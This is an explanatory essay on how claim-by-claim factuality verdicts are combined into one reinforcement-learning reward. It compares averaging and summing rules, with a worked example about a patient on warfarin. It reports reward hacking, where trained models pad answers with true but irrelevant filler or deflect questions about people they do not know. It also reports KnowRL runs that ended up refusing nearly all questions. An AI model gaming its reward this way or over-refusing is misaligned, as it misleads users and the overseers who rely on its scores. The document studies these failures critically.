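# Turning Claim-by-Claim Judgments of a Long Answer into One Training Reward

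## How a long answer becomes a list of judged claims and then one reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model, called the *policy*, writes an answer, and some procedure gives that answer a number, called the *reward*. Training then adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. For a maths problem, the reward is easy to compute because a program can check the final result. A long answer to a medical or legal question has no single result to check. It may contain dozens of statements, and the wrong ones may matter a great deal or hardly at all.

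One way to deal with this is to judge each statement separately. A *claim* is a single statement in an answer that is true or false by itself. A *verdict* is the judgment of whether evidence supports a claim, sometimes with a grade of how much harm the claim could do. Training still needs one number per answer, so somebody has to choose a formula, the *aggregation rule*, that turns all the verdicts into a single reward. This rule determines which mistakes lower the reward and which ones the model can make up for elsewhere in the answer.

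### From answer to verdicts

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built a complete version of the process at Meta. The policy writes a chain of reasoning and then an answer. A language model extractor lists the answer's claims, and the system uses each claim as a Google Search query. A *verifier*, here another language model call, checks the claim against the search results and returns a verdict. A formula then computes the reward from the total number of claims, the number of supported claims, and a language model's judgment of whether the answer is better than one from a reference model.

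The checking software that Chen and colleagues started from took about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for training because every step produces a new batch of answers. They cut the time to under five seconds by running the extraction, searches and verdicts in parallel.

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu (2025) did all the searching before training. They sampled eight answers per question from the base model, extracted the claims, and checked each one against a copy of Wikipedia, which could support it, refute it, or not provide enough information. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant items, became a checklist for that question. During training, the system marks each checklist item as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it, or missing from it. A small model trained on the earlier verdicts also scores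 each claim in the answer between 0 and 1, without retrieval.

The "missing" label records an *omission*, something the answer should have said but did not. An extractor can list only what an answer states, so omissions normally get no verdict. A checklist can identify an omission only if it includes the missing fact. Li and colleagues draw their checklist from the base model's own answers, so it would not include a warning that the base model never gave in eight attempts.

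### FActScore and VeriScore

Claim-by-claim scoring took its familiar form as a measuring tool, before anyone trained models this way at scale. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, wanted to know how accurate language models' biographies of real people were. They broke each biography into *atomic facts*, short statements that carry one piece of information each, and checked every one against Wikipedia. The score of an answer $y$ with the list of atomic facts $A_y$ is the share that Wikipedia supports:

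$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\text{Wikipedia supports } a]$$

Judging whole sentences would have been too coarse, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. Human annotators gave ChatGPT a score of 58%. The formula measures *precision*, the share of an answer's claims that are supported, but not *coverage*, the share of what the answer should say that it includes. It also gives every fact the same weight. Min and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and they chose biographies partly because their assumptions hold reasonably well there. Equal weight is much harder to defend for advice about drugs.

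Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adapted the method to less tidy kinds of text. Their extractor keeps only *verifiable* claims, which describe a single event or state with identifying details such as time and place. It skips opinions, fiction and advice. It works through the answer sentence by sentence, using up to three earlier sentences and one later one to replace words like "it" or "she" with names. The system then searches Google for each claim, and the verifier reads up to ten results. Song and colleagues began with a separate label for claims that the evidence contradicts. But when human annotators went through 320 claims, the search results contradicted only 9 and left 135 open, so the final version labels both groups "unsupported". An "unsupported" verdict therefore usually means that the search did not settle the matter, rather than that the claim was shown to be false.

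VeriScore also adds a rough measure of coverage. With $S$ supported claims out of $|C|$, and a target number $K$, it computes

$$P = \frac{S}{|C|}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and sets the score to zero when $S$ is zero. $K$ is the median number of claims that models produce for that kind of prompt, for instance 26 for biographies and 32 for a set of detailed questions about objects and concepts. An answer to one of those questions with 30 claims, 24 of them supported, has $P = 0.80$ and $R = 0.75$, for a score of about 0.77. Note that $R$ is purely a matter of volume. Any 32 supported claims earn full marks, whichever ones they are. The metric is still in everyday use: *Only Say What You Know* (2026) adopts it as its main yardstick, with GPT-5 doing the extraction and checking.

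An extractor that follows the VeriScore definition should skip advice, which is awkward in medicine. It would keep "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin" as a verifiable claim but drop "Do not take ibuprofen", although the patient gets much the same protection from either sentence.

### What training does with the reward

Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues both train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt (64 in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments), and each answer gets a reward. Training compares each reward with the group's average, because a reward means little without others for the same prompt to compare it with. If four answers earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the average is 0.7, so training makes the first answer more likely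 and the last one less likely, and does not push the middle two in either direction. PPO, the older method that GRPO modifies, needs a second model of about the same size to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group average instead.

An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward. Many versions also divide this difference by the spread of rewards in the group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the other answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every reward in the group leaves the advantages unchanged. An aggregation rule therefore influences the model through how it ranks the answers and how far apart it scores them, and the absolute scale of its rewards hardly matters.

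In the basic version of GRPO, every token of an answer (a word or a piece of one) receives the same advantage, whatever the verdict on the claim it belongs to. Training therefore makes a dangerous sentence more likely if it appears in an above-average answer, and a correct warning less likely if it appears in a below-average one. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a separate reward for each step of a mathematical argument, which worked better than a single reward at the end. But the Meta and Baidu systems both reduce a long answer to one number.

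GRPO usually includes a *KL penalty*, which penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model from which training started. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a penalty for raising the probability of answers that were improbable under the reference model. Without it, training can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that score well only because the reward has errors. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that the penalty also helps the model keep its general abilities.

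How much protection does this give against a badly chosen aggregation rule? In the idealised case, where training finds the best possible trade-off between the reward $r$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$, the final policy $\pi^*$ relates to the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. After training, the higher-reward answer is 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 0.1$, and 7.4 times as likely at $\beta = 0.05$. A stronger penalty brings this ratio closer to 1 but never below it. If the rule gives a dangerous answer a higher reward than a safe one, the penalty limits the damage, especially when the reference model would rarely have written the dangerous answer, but training still raises that answer's probability relative to the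 safe one's. Some recipes omit the penalty. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) does so for simplicity and to save memory.

### Three answers to one patient

An invented example makes the rules easier to compare. A patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has sprained an ankle and asks what to take for it. The most important fact is that ibuprofen, which many people would take, raises the risk of serious bleeding in someone on warfarin. The policy writes three answers, and we assume for now that the verifier makes no mistakes.

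Answer A is long and mostly excellent. It explains what a sprain is, how to rest and ice the ankle, and when to see a doctor. It gives the wrong year for warfarin's arrival on the market, which is harmless, but it also makes the dangerous error of telling the patient that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. Answer B is equally long and has five small errors like the wrong year, but it warns the patient not to take ibuprofen. Answer C makes only four statements, about ice, rest, elevation and healing time. All four are correct, but it doesn't mention ibuprofen.

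| | Claims | Correct | Trivially wrong | Dangerous | Warns against ibuprofen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Answer B | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Answer C | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | No |

A could deserve the highest score because it has the most correct claims, B because it has the one sentence the patient most needs, and C because it has no errors. If the three form a GRPO group, the aggregation rule decides which kind of answer the model learns to write more often. Plain supported-or-unsupported verdicts provide little information for ranking them, because the wrong year and the false reassurance about ibuprofen get the same label, and what C leaves out gets no label.

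### The number of claims depends on who does the splitting

The number of claims depends on the extractor as well as the answer, although the table treats it as a property of the answer alone. Extractors differ a lot. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) ran six splitting methods over the same machine-written biographies and counted only the claims that the original sentence asserts. The method that found the fewest averaged 20.0 claims per biography, FActScore's own method about 32, and the method that found the most 42.3. The biographies' FActScores also varied with the method.

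Suppose answer A includes the sentence "Ibuprofen, an anti-inflammatory sold without prescription, is safe to take with warfarin." A coarse extractor returns one claim, which is false. A fine extractor returns three claims, that ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory, that it is sold without prescription, and that it is safe with warfarin. The first two are true. If the fine extractor found 20 claims in answer A, 18 of them correct, the coarse one would find 18, with 16 correct. Any rule based on the number or share of correct claims therefore rewards the dangerous sentence more after the finer split. A rule that only checks whether the answer contains an error is less sensitive to the split, because both extractors return the false claim, though a longer list also gives a fallible verifier more chances to reject a true one.

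Splitting a sentence into claims can also remove what makes it dangerous. A poor extractor turns "Since you are on warfarin, ibuprofen is a good way to bring the swelling down" into "the patient takes warfarin" and "ibuprofen reduces swelling". Both claims are true, but the harm was in the connection between them. Song and colleagues found the same problem in a sentence saying that a 1968 karate title "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation. Checking the title and the reputation separately does not check whether one solidified the other. Their extractor keeps such details together, but this produces longer claims, which tend to be judged unsupported because the search results have to support every part. Claims from its explanatory answers averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's biography claims.

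Splitting an answer too finely is also a problem, because one opinion can be counted several times. SAFE, an earlier metric built on FActScore's prompt, split a description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. *Core* (2024) gives a cruder example, in which a biography that repeats "Biden is a human." ten times can earn perfect precision. It proposes keeping only claims that are informative and do not repeat one another. This helps, but someone still has to decide what counts as informative.

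Using a single extractor does not fix the number of claims either. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods of training for factual accuracy. They ran the same answers through VeriScore twice and got identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. Two of the authors also labelled 300 extracted claims by hand, and both judged that 24 were not claims. GRPO trains on even small differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so when two answers are about equally good, a rule that counts claims may reinforce one over the other because of how the extractor happened to divide them into claims.

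## Averaging: rewarding the share of claims that are correct

The simplest way to turn a list of verdicts into one number is to average them. If each supported claim counts as 1 and each unsupported claim as 0, the average is the answer's precision, $P = S/T$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims.

Among the three answers to the patient on warfarin, A scores 18/20 = 0.90, B scores 15/20 = 0.75 and C scores 4/4 = 1.00. In a GRPO group of these three, the average reward is about 0.88. Training therefore makes C more likely (its advantage is +0.12) and hardly changes A (+0.02). It makes B less likely (−0.13), even though B is the only answer that warns the patient about ibuprofen.

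### When an extra claim pays

Suppose an answer has $T$ claims, of which $S$ are true on average, and the model could add one more that is true with probability $p$. The expected precision changes by

$$\frac{S+p}{T+1}-\frac{S}{T}=\frac{p-S/T}{T+1}$$

This is positive only if $p$ exceeds $S/T$, the answer's current average. A claim that is 90% likely to be true raises the expected average of an answer currently at 0.80 and lowers that of an answer at 0.95, whatever the claim is about.

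Say the model has three things it could tell the patient, with a 99%, a 95% and an 80% chance of being true. Stating all three gives an expected precision of 0.913, leaving out the least certain gives 0.97, and stating only the first gives 0.99. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the answer with the highest expected precision consists of the single surest claim, or of several equally sure ones. (An answer with no claims would be 0/0, which scoring programs usually set to zero, so the model does have to say something.)

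Averaging can discourage useful claims, because the claims a model is surest of are rarely the most useful. If the model is 90% sure that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, and the rest of its answer averages 0.95, including the warning lowers its expected reward. Precise claims generally suffer, because there are more ways to get a specific dose or filing deadline wrong than a general remark about doses or deadlines. *Core* lists two common tricks for raising precision: stating vague facts that are trivially true for the task, and repeating facts, as its Biden example does.

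### Dilution

The dangerous ibuprofen error lowers answer A's score by only 0.05, the same as the wrong year. Correcting it would raise the score to 19/20 = 0.95, but the model could also reach 0.95 by leaving the error in place and adding 20 true claims about ankles, which gives 38/40. Each error in an answer of $T$ claims lowers the score by $1/T$, so every error matters less as the answer gets longer.

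Averaging therefore allows *compensation*, which means making up for a bad claim with good ones. To add one false claim and keep an average of $P$, the model must also add $P/(1-P)$ true claims, which is nine at an average of 0.90 and 19 at 0.95. These true claims can be unrelated to the false one and to the question. A true claim that does not help answer the question is a *filler claim*, and a language model can produce these almost without limit.

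A model can easily raise precision by deleting claims it is unsure of, which shortens the answer, or by keeping them and adding claims it is sure of, which lengthens it. Strictly speaking, the optimum is a very short answer, but a model that starts with many errors gains from both methods.

### Choosing between answers by their precision

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) used precision to choose between finished answers. They trained Llama-2 70B with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses a fixed set of answer pairs to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. For each instruction that called for facts, they sampled several answers from the model, measured the share of correct facts in each, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. They discarded pairs whose answers differed by more than half a point on a five-point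 scale for instruction following.

They compared these pairs with ordinary ones, chosen only for how well the answer followed the instruction. The fact columns below show averages per answer on 241 fact-seeking instructions. The win rate is against the model trained on ordinary pairs, over a broader set of 805 instructions.

| Training pairs | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Precision (%) | Win rate (%) |
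|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 16.7 | 29.0 | 38.6 | 27.1 |
| Ordinary | 22.9 | 34.6 | 41.6 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 17.5 | 19.0 | 48.2 | 40.8 |
| Both | 23.1 | 28.7 | 45.0 | 51.7 |

Training on precision pairs alone removed a third of the wrong facts and added hardly any correct ones. On biographies, it removed some wrong facts and some correct ones. This is roughly what the derivation predicts, but the model came nowhere near a one-claim answer, probably in part because the pairs were fixed before training and the discard rule had removed the most lopsided ones. Answers to the fact-seeking instructions became 23% longer, while the number of facts in them fell by 20%.

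Leaving things out is often right. When asked for a biography of Marianne McAndrew, about whom it knew little, the model trained on ordinary pairs wrote a detailed life with many errors. Adding the precision pairs produced a shorter answer. But the lower win rate for precision pairs alone suggests that the model also became less helpful than it could have been. FActScore, the metric Lin and colleagues used for evaluation, normally penalizes answers with fewer than ten facts. They switched this penalty off because they expected their separate instruction-following test to catch answers that were too thin. Turning it on would discourage very short answers, but an answer could avoid the penalty by including any ten facts.

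A high-precision answer is a good training example only if the model could have known what is in it. In a pilot experiment on the smaller Llama-2 7B, Lin and colleagues used preference pairs that favored the more accurate of the model's own biographies, and its FActScore rose from 37.9 to 41.6. When the pairs instead favored biographies the model had written with the help of retrieved documents, which were much more accurate, the score fell from 35.7 to 23.5. Lin and colleagues think the second set of pairs taught the model to write about things it did not know.

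### Precision as a reward during training

Chen and colleagues at Meta moved from fixed pairs to GRPO, with new answers scored at every step. They expected a reward for precision alone to shorten the answers, since it is much easier to state one correct fact than fifty. Their preliminary stages supported this expectation. For supervised fine-tuning, they sampled ten answers per question, using a new prompt that asked for reasoning first, and kept the most precise one. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. When they built DPO pairs, they required the two answers to be within 10% of each other in length, because the more accurate answer tended to be shorter and the model would otherwise learn to write shorter answers.

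Their GRPO reward has three terms:

$$r = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+S) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{judge prefers the answer}]$$

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second is a bonus for detail that grows more slowly with each additional supported claim. The third depends on whether the untrained model judges the answer being scored to be better than its own answer to the same question. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 regardless of its content.

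The third term is there because of answers like one the model gave in an early experiment. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it replied that Wildes is an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could offer information on immigration law instead. It then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and many supported claims, but all it told the reader about Wildes was his profession.

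Chen and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of the terms and averaged the results over six sets of questions. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the untrained model's, so a win rate below 50% means GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers more often than not.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
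| None (untrained model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision and detail together raised both, even though a bonus for detail might be expected to lower precision by pushing the model beyond what it knows best. This model had the highest precision of all but the lowest win rate. When Chen and colleagues looked more closely at its answers, they found general statements that were correct but had little to do with the question. This is *reward hacking*, raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, and it does not show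 up in either precision or the count of supported claims.

Adding the relevance term to precision lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by almost 11 points, which seems like an excellent trade. They chose this version as their main model. Its answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York shows the improvement and some of the remaining problem. The untrained model had invented a deadly riot in 1839 and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as one of the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model left out both errors, but it gave the street address and the founding date twice each and included the obvious claim that a major medical center is equipped to handle emergencies.

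I would not draw conclusions from small differences between the rows, because the table doesn't show how much results vary across repeated runs. The detail bonus at $\lambda = 0.01$ is also tiny. Going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds about 0.002 to the reward. That may add up over thousands of steps, or part of the gap between the second and third rows may be chance. Chen and colleagues also didn't have people check the results, because of the cost. The large gap in win rates between the models trained with and without the relevance term is less likely to be due to chance.

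### Why the number of supported claims went up

Under the precision term alone, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 per answer, contrary to the simple prediction that they would fall. Total claims fell from about 46 to 40, but the model replaced many of its false claims with true ones rather than just deleting them.

Part of the explanation is the 1 in the denominator. The first term equals $P \cdot T/(T+1)$, so a flawless answer scores 0.50 with one claim, 0.80 with four and 0.95 with twenty. Amatya and colleagues, who reproduced the method, also observe that at equal precision the answer with more claims gets the higher reward. With the new denominator, the earlier derivation shows that an extra claim raises the expected reward if $p$ is greater than $S/(T+1)$, which is always a little below the answer's precision. A model with an endless supply of equally certain claims can therefore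 always raise its expected reward by adding another.

Adding 1 to the denominator makes a great difference to very short answers and almost none to long ones. For example, an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 scores 30/41 = 0.732. Another claim of average reliability (75%) raises the expected score by 0.0004, while a claim that is certain to be true raises it by 0.006, about fifteen times as much. The added 1 therefore prevents answers from collapsing to a single claim, but at ordinary lengths averaging itself creates a much stronger incentive, which favours claims that are surer than the rest.

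When the average is low, adding almost any claim that is probably correct will raise it. The untrained model's precision was 45%, so at the start any claim with better than even odds would have raised the score of a typical answer. The predicted one-claim answer is the endpoint of unlimited optimization of plain precision. A model that starts at 45% and stops at 70% can still raise its score by adding claims that are more likely to be correct than its current average. Some of these additions will be relevant knowledge that it had left out, and some will be filler. The win rate of 43.5% suggests a good deal of filler, and Chen and colleagues read it the same way.

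The added 1 also changes the ranking of the three answers about the ankle. A, which tells a patient on warfarin to go ahead with ibuprofen, now ranks first with 18/21 = 0.86. C, the short answer that previously ranked first, scores 4/5 = 0.80, and B scores 15/21 = 0.71. The relevance term might not raise B above A. Even if the judge preferred B to the reference answer and did not prefer A, B would score 0.71 + 0.10 = 0.81, still below A.

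### The independent reproduction

The Meta method is one of five that Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce. They trained all five on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Meta had used, and scored them with the same verifier on biographies and on general fact-seeking instructions. None gave a substantial gain over the original model. With the Meta reward, precision fell from 35.1% to 34.2% on biographies and rose from 61.8% to 62.4% on the other instructions.

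Both statistically significant gains are weak. The Meta method raised F1@K, the VeriScore combination of precision and coverage, by 0.017 on biographies after irrelevant claims were removed, but this gain disappears with a slightly different value of $K$. The other gain belongs to FAITH, a method trained on short quiz answers, whose biographies had shrunk to about three words. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, at 37.4%, but averaged only 0.4 supported claims per answer. On the general instructions its precision was 10.1%, but only because most answers contained no claims and therefore scored zero. Without those answers it would have been 78.1%. FAITH was not trained to maximize precision, but its scores show that a method can do well on an average while making very few claims, and that the result depends heavily on how empty answers are treated.

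I don't think this damages Meta's results much. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 training steps, about 11% of the published number. They trained only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the model, whereas Meta trained the whole model. They ran each method once. The average reward rose only slightly, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. They had predicted a small gain, and they describe the run as a test of a tenth of the training budget, not of the method.

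In a separate comparison that followed Meta's setup more closely, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on the general instructions, compared with published gains of 21 and 20 points. The number of supported claims fell slightly on both. On the common benchmark, where the supervised model was also tested on its own, most of the drop in supported claims had occurred before GRPO began. This is consistent with Meta's results, where fine-tuning on the most precise of ten answers reduced detail and reinforcement learning then restored it. The reproduction may have stopped training before the detail recovered.

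*Only Say What You Know*, another outside test, used the same kind of reward as a baseline for a different method. The reward raised average F1@K from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 69.2 for Qwen3-14B, but lowered it by about half a point for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. So the reward can work outside Meta, though how well seems to depend a lot on the model.

Amatya and colleagues also retrained the method of Lin and colleagues at its original size of 70 billion parameters. The resulting model scored 2.6 points higher in FActScore on biographies than a model given ordinary preference training, compared with 5.6 points higher in the original. But its win rate against the ordinarily trained model was 37.7%, whereas Lin and colleagues had reported 51.2% and concluded that their method improved accuracy without reducing helpfulness. Amatya and colleagues had to substitute their own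 reward models and a newer judge, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Still, their result makes me doubt that the accuracy gain never reduces helpfulness.

### How much the reward pays for filler

The reproduction is more informative about filler claims, because measuring how they affect the reward does not require a long training run. Amatya and colleagues had a language model label each claim as relevant to the question or not, then plotted the Meta reward against the number of supported but irrelevant claims in each biography. The reward rose with that number, even in a run that included the relevance term.

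Their examples closely resemble the Leon Wildes example. Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it might have no information on him and went on to explain what garden designers do. The precision term for this answer was 0.93. For a humorist called Shaolin it described the Shaolin Temple (0.84), and for Alexandre Hohagen it explained the origin of the name Alexandre (0.75). These answers come from a run trained without the relevance term, but that term could have added at most 0.1 to any competing answer's score. If another answer in the same group had attempted a real biography of Suarez and got 10 of 20 claims right, it would have scored 10/21 = 0.48, or 0.58 with the full 0.1 for relevance, well below the 0.93 for the answer about garden designers.

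I would read the plot with some care because it combines answers to different questions, while GRPO compares answers to the same question. If the model gives safe generalities mostly for people it has no information about, the rising line partly reflects which people it was asked about. The hypothetical comparison with a second Suarez answer is closer to what happens in training, and it supports the same conclusion.

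It is less clear whether training with this reward increased filler. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision for every model that wrote long answers, by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the general instructions. On biographies, the untrained model lost 7 points and the model trained with the Meta reward lost only 4. On the general instructions, the untrained model lost 13 points and the Meta-trained model lost 15. Filler is evidently common even in answers from models that were not rewarded for it. These losses are upper limits, because a human audit confirmed only 55% of the labeling model's judgments that a claim was irrelevant.

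### Counting only what the answer needs

One remedy for filler is to stop giving credit for it. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite kind of reward, which scores an answer by how much of a rubric (a list of things it should contain) it covers. Training on coverage alone produced complete but long-winded answers, with more unnecessary and incorrect content. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the trained model's answers won only 22.1% of comparisons with the untrained model's.

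They then added a more strictly defined precision term, which requires each unit of the answer to be both correct and necessary. The rubric determines what is necessary, and a separate grader checks the facts. Answers became shorter while covering about as much of the rubric. The win rate rose to 74.1% on HealthBench and from 10.6% to 68.0% on another set of medical questions. Precision on its own encourages a model to say too little or to pad, but here it helped offset a reward that encouraged the model to say too much.

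With this definition, the 20 extra claims about ankles would lower answer A's score instead of raising it, because they would add to the denominator but not the numerator. But necessary claims can still dilute an error. An answer with 19 correct and useful claims and one false reassurance about ibuprofen would score 0.95, the same as if its one flaw had been an unnecessary sentence about the history of warfarin.

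## Summing: credit for each correct claim and a charge for each wrong one

Under averaging, an error counts for less as the answer gets longer. A sum avoids this by giving a credit $b$ for every correct claim and subtracting a charge $h$ for every wrong one:

$$r = bS - hW$$

Here $S$ is the number of supported claims and $W$ the number of unsupported ones. Each unsupported claim lowers the reward by $h$, however many claims the answer contains.

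With $b = h = 1$, answer A scores 18 − 2 = 16, B scores 15 − 5 = 10 and C scores 4. The group's average is 10, so training makes A more likely and C less likely, and leaves B alone. Summing therefore favours A, the long answer that recommends ibuprofen, whereas averaging favoured C, the short answer that never mentions it.

### How sure the model must be

Suppose the model could add a claim that is true with probability $p$. The expected reward changes by $pb - (1-p)h$, which is positive when

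$$p > \frac{h}{h+b}$$

If the credit and the charge are equal, a claim is worth stating when it is more likely true than false. If the charge is nine times the credit, the claim must be more than 90% likely to be true.

This threshold does not depend on $S$ or $T$. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the correctness of several claims is correlated, so a claim adds the same expected reward to any answer. Under averaging, a model that was 90% sure about the danger of ibuprofen lowered its expected reward by including the warning in an answer that otherwise averaged 0.95. With $b = h = 1$, the warning adds 0.8 to the expected sum regardless of what else the answer contains.

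The rule also rewards a model whose confidence estimates separate likely claims from unlikely ones. Suppose there are ten possible claims, five with a 90% chance of being true and five with a 30% chance. A model that can't tell them apart assigns each a 60% chance and states all ten, for an expected reward of 2 at $b = h = 1$. A model that can tell them apart states only the first five, which raises the expected reward to 4.

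*Only Say What You Know* teaches this kind of selection through examples rather than a reward. It labels each step of a model's reasoning as reliable if the share of supported claims in it reaches a threshold, and unreliable otherwise. The paper argues that this threshold is roughly the best choice when the two kinds of mistake are not equally bad. GPT-5 then rewrites the training answers to keep what the reliable steps support. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the results gave an average F1@K of 71.8, compared with 68.0 for the Meta-style reward. A baseline that declined whole questions when uncertain scored only 24.2, partly because F1@K gives zero to an answer without claims, and partly because refusing a whole question also discards the claims the model could have gotten right.

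If the model also receives a reward of $a$ for not answering, the threshold rises, and it should answer only when $p > (h+a)/(h+b)$. Amatya and colleagues worked this out for KnowRL, a method for short factual questions that gives 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. With these rewards, a model should refuse whenever it is less than two-thirds sure.

Four of their KnowRL training runs ended with the model refusing at least 97% of questions. A fifth run refused only 0.2%, which they attribute to supervised fine-tuning beforehand and a lower learning rate. But its average reward was about −0.64, and refusing everything would have earned at least 0, even with the full penalty for bad formatting. The model kept answering because training had not found the policy with the highest reward.

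### Length, trivia and bought-back errors

The threshold is the same for a warning and a piece of trivia. At $b = h = 1$, each filler claim that is 99% certain adds 0.98 to the expected reward. Chen and colleagues describe an extreme case, a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in response to every question. A sum would give this useless model credit for every fact in the article.

A false claim is also easy to offset. It takes $h/b$ true claims, so at $b = h$ a single one is enough. Deleting the reassurance about ibuprofen would raise answer A's score from 16 to 17, and so would keeping it and adding one true sentence about ankles.

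A larger charge makes errors harder to offset with correct claims, but it also penalizes harmless errors more. At $b = 1$ and $h = 9$, A scores 0, B scores −30 and C scores 4, so the model learns to write like C. No positive values of $b$ and $h$ can put B above A, because A has more correct claims and fewer wrong ones. B can outscore A only if the rule penalizes a dangerous error more than a wrong date, or gives specific credit for the warning.

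A sum also depends heavily on how the extractor splits sentences. The earlier sentence says that ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory, is sold without prescription and is safe with warfarin. At $b = h = 1$, it scores −1 if the extractor treats it as a single false claim, but +1 if the extractor splits it into two true claims and one false one, in which case the model gains reward by writing it.

### A fixed cost per claim

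One way to discourage long lists of claims is to charge for every claim, true or false. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, use

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{N}(z_k - \epsilon)$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is correct and 0 otherwise. Their reason for the cost $\epsilon$ is that without it a model could raise its reward by producing a large number of claims, many of them wrong.

This is the original sum with $b = 1-\epsilon$ and $h = \epsilon$, so the confidence threshold is $\epsilon$. At Liu and Wang's main setting of $\epsilon = 0.6$, a correct claim earns 0.4 and a wrong one loses 0.6. They expect $\epsilon$ to encourage claims that are both accurate and necessary. The formula does encourage accuracy, but it doesn't discourage filler, because a true but unnecessary claim still earns 0.4. A scores 6, B scores 3 and C scores 1.6, the same order as before.

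Separate checks have to deal with irrelevance. The model writes its reasoning and then its own list of claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The sum applies only if the output has the right format and automated judges score it high enough on relevance, whether the claims are checkable, and whether they match the reasoning. Otherwise, the whole output gets −1. The relevance judge looks at the answer as a whole, so a few filler claims in an otherwise relevant answer could pass.

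The −1 penalty is not the lowest possible reward. An output with 20 claims, 9 of them correct, can meet every condition and still score 9 − 12 = −3, so the model would have scored higher by breaking the format and taking the −1. Listing only a few surer claims would have scored higher still, so the model has a better option than breaking the format. Even so, a penalty for failure should normally be lower than any score an acceptable answer can get.

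Liu and Wang trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in stages. After supervised fine-tuning, a first round of GRPO taught the model to meet the conditions. DPO then taught it to state better confidences, using pairs of outputs with the same claims but different confidences. Only the last stage used the summed reward, which it applied to the words of the claims but not to the stated confidences. When the model answers users, the system drops claims with a confidence below 0.8 and writes the final answer from the rest.

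| Share of claims correct (%) | FactBench | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' method | 77.1 | 79.4 | 47.1 |
| After training on the conditions | 78.1 | 83.7 | 49.2 |
| After training on confidence | 82.5 | 89.8 | 64.7 |
| After training on the sum | 84.4 | 90.2 | 65.9 |

Liu and Wang's final results are much better than those of Chen and colleagues, but the sum accounts for little of the improvement. It added between 0.4 and 1.9 points, whereas the confidence stage added between 4.4 and 15.5. The confidence stage did not directly teach the model new facts, so part of its gain probably comes from the filter, which can remove more false claims once the confidences indicate which claims are likely to be true. The comparison between methods is also inexact, because VeriScore extracted the claims from Chen and colleagues' answers, while Liu and Wang's model lists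 its own. A model that writes its own list can also raise the sum by splitting one true statement into two.

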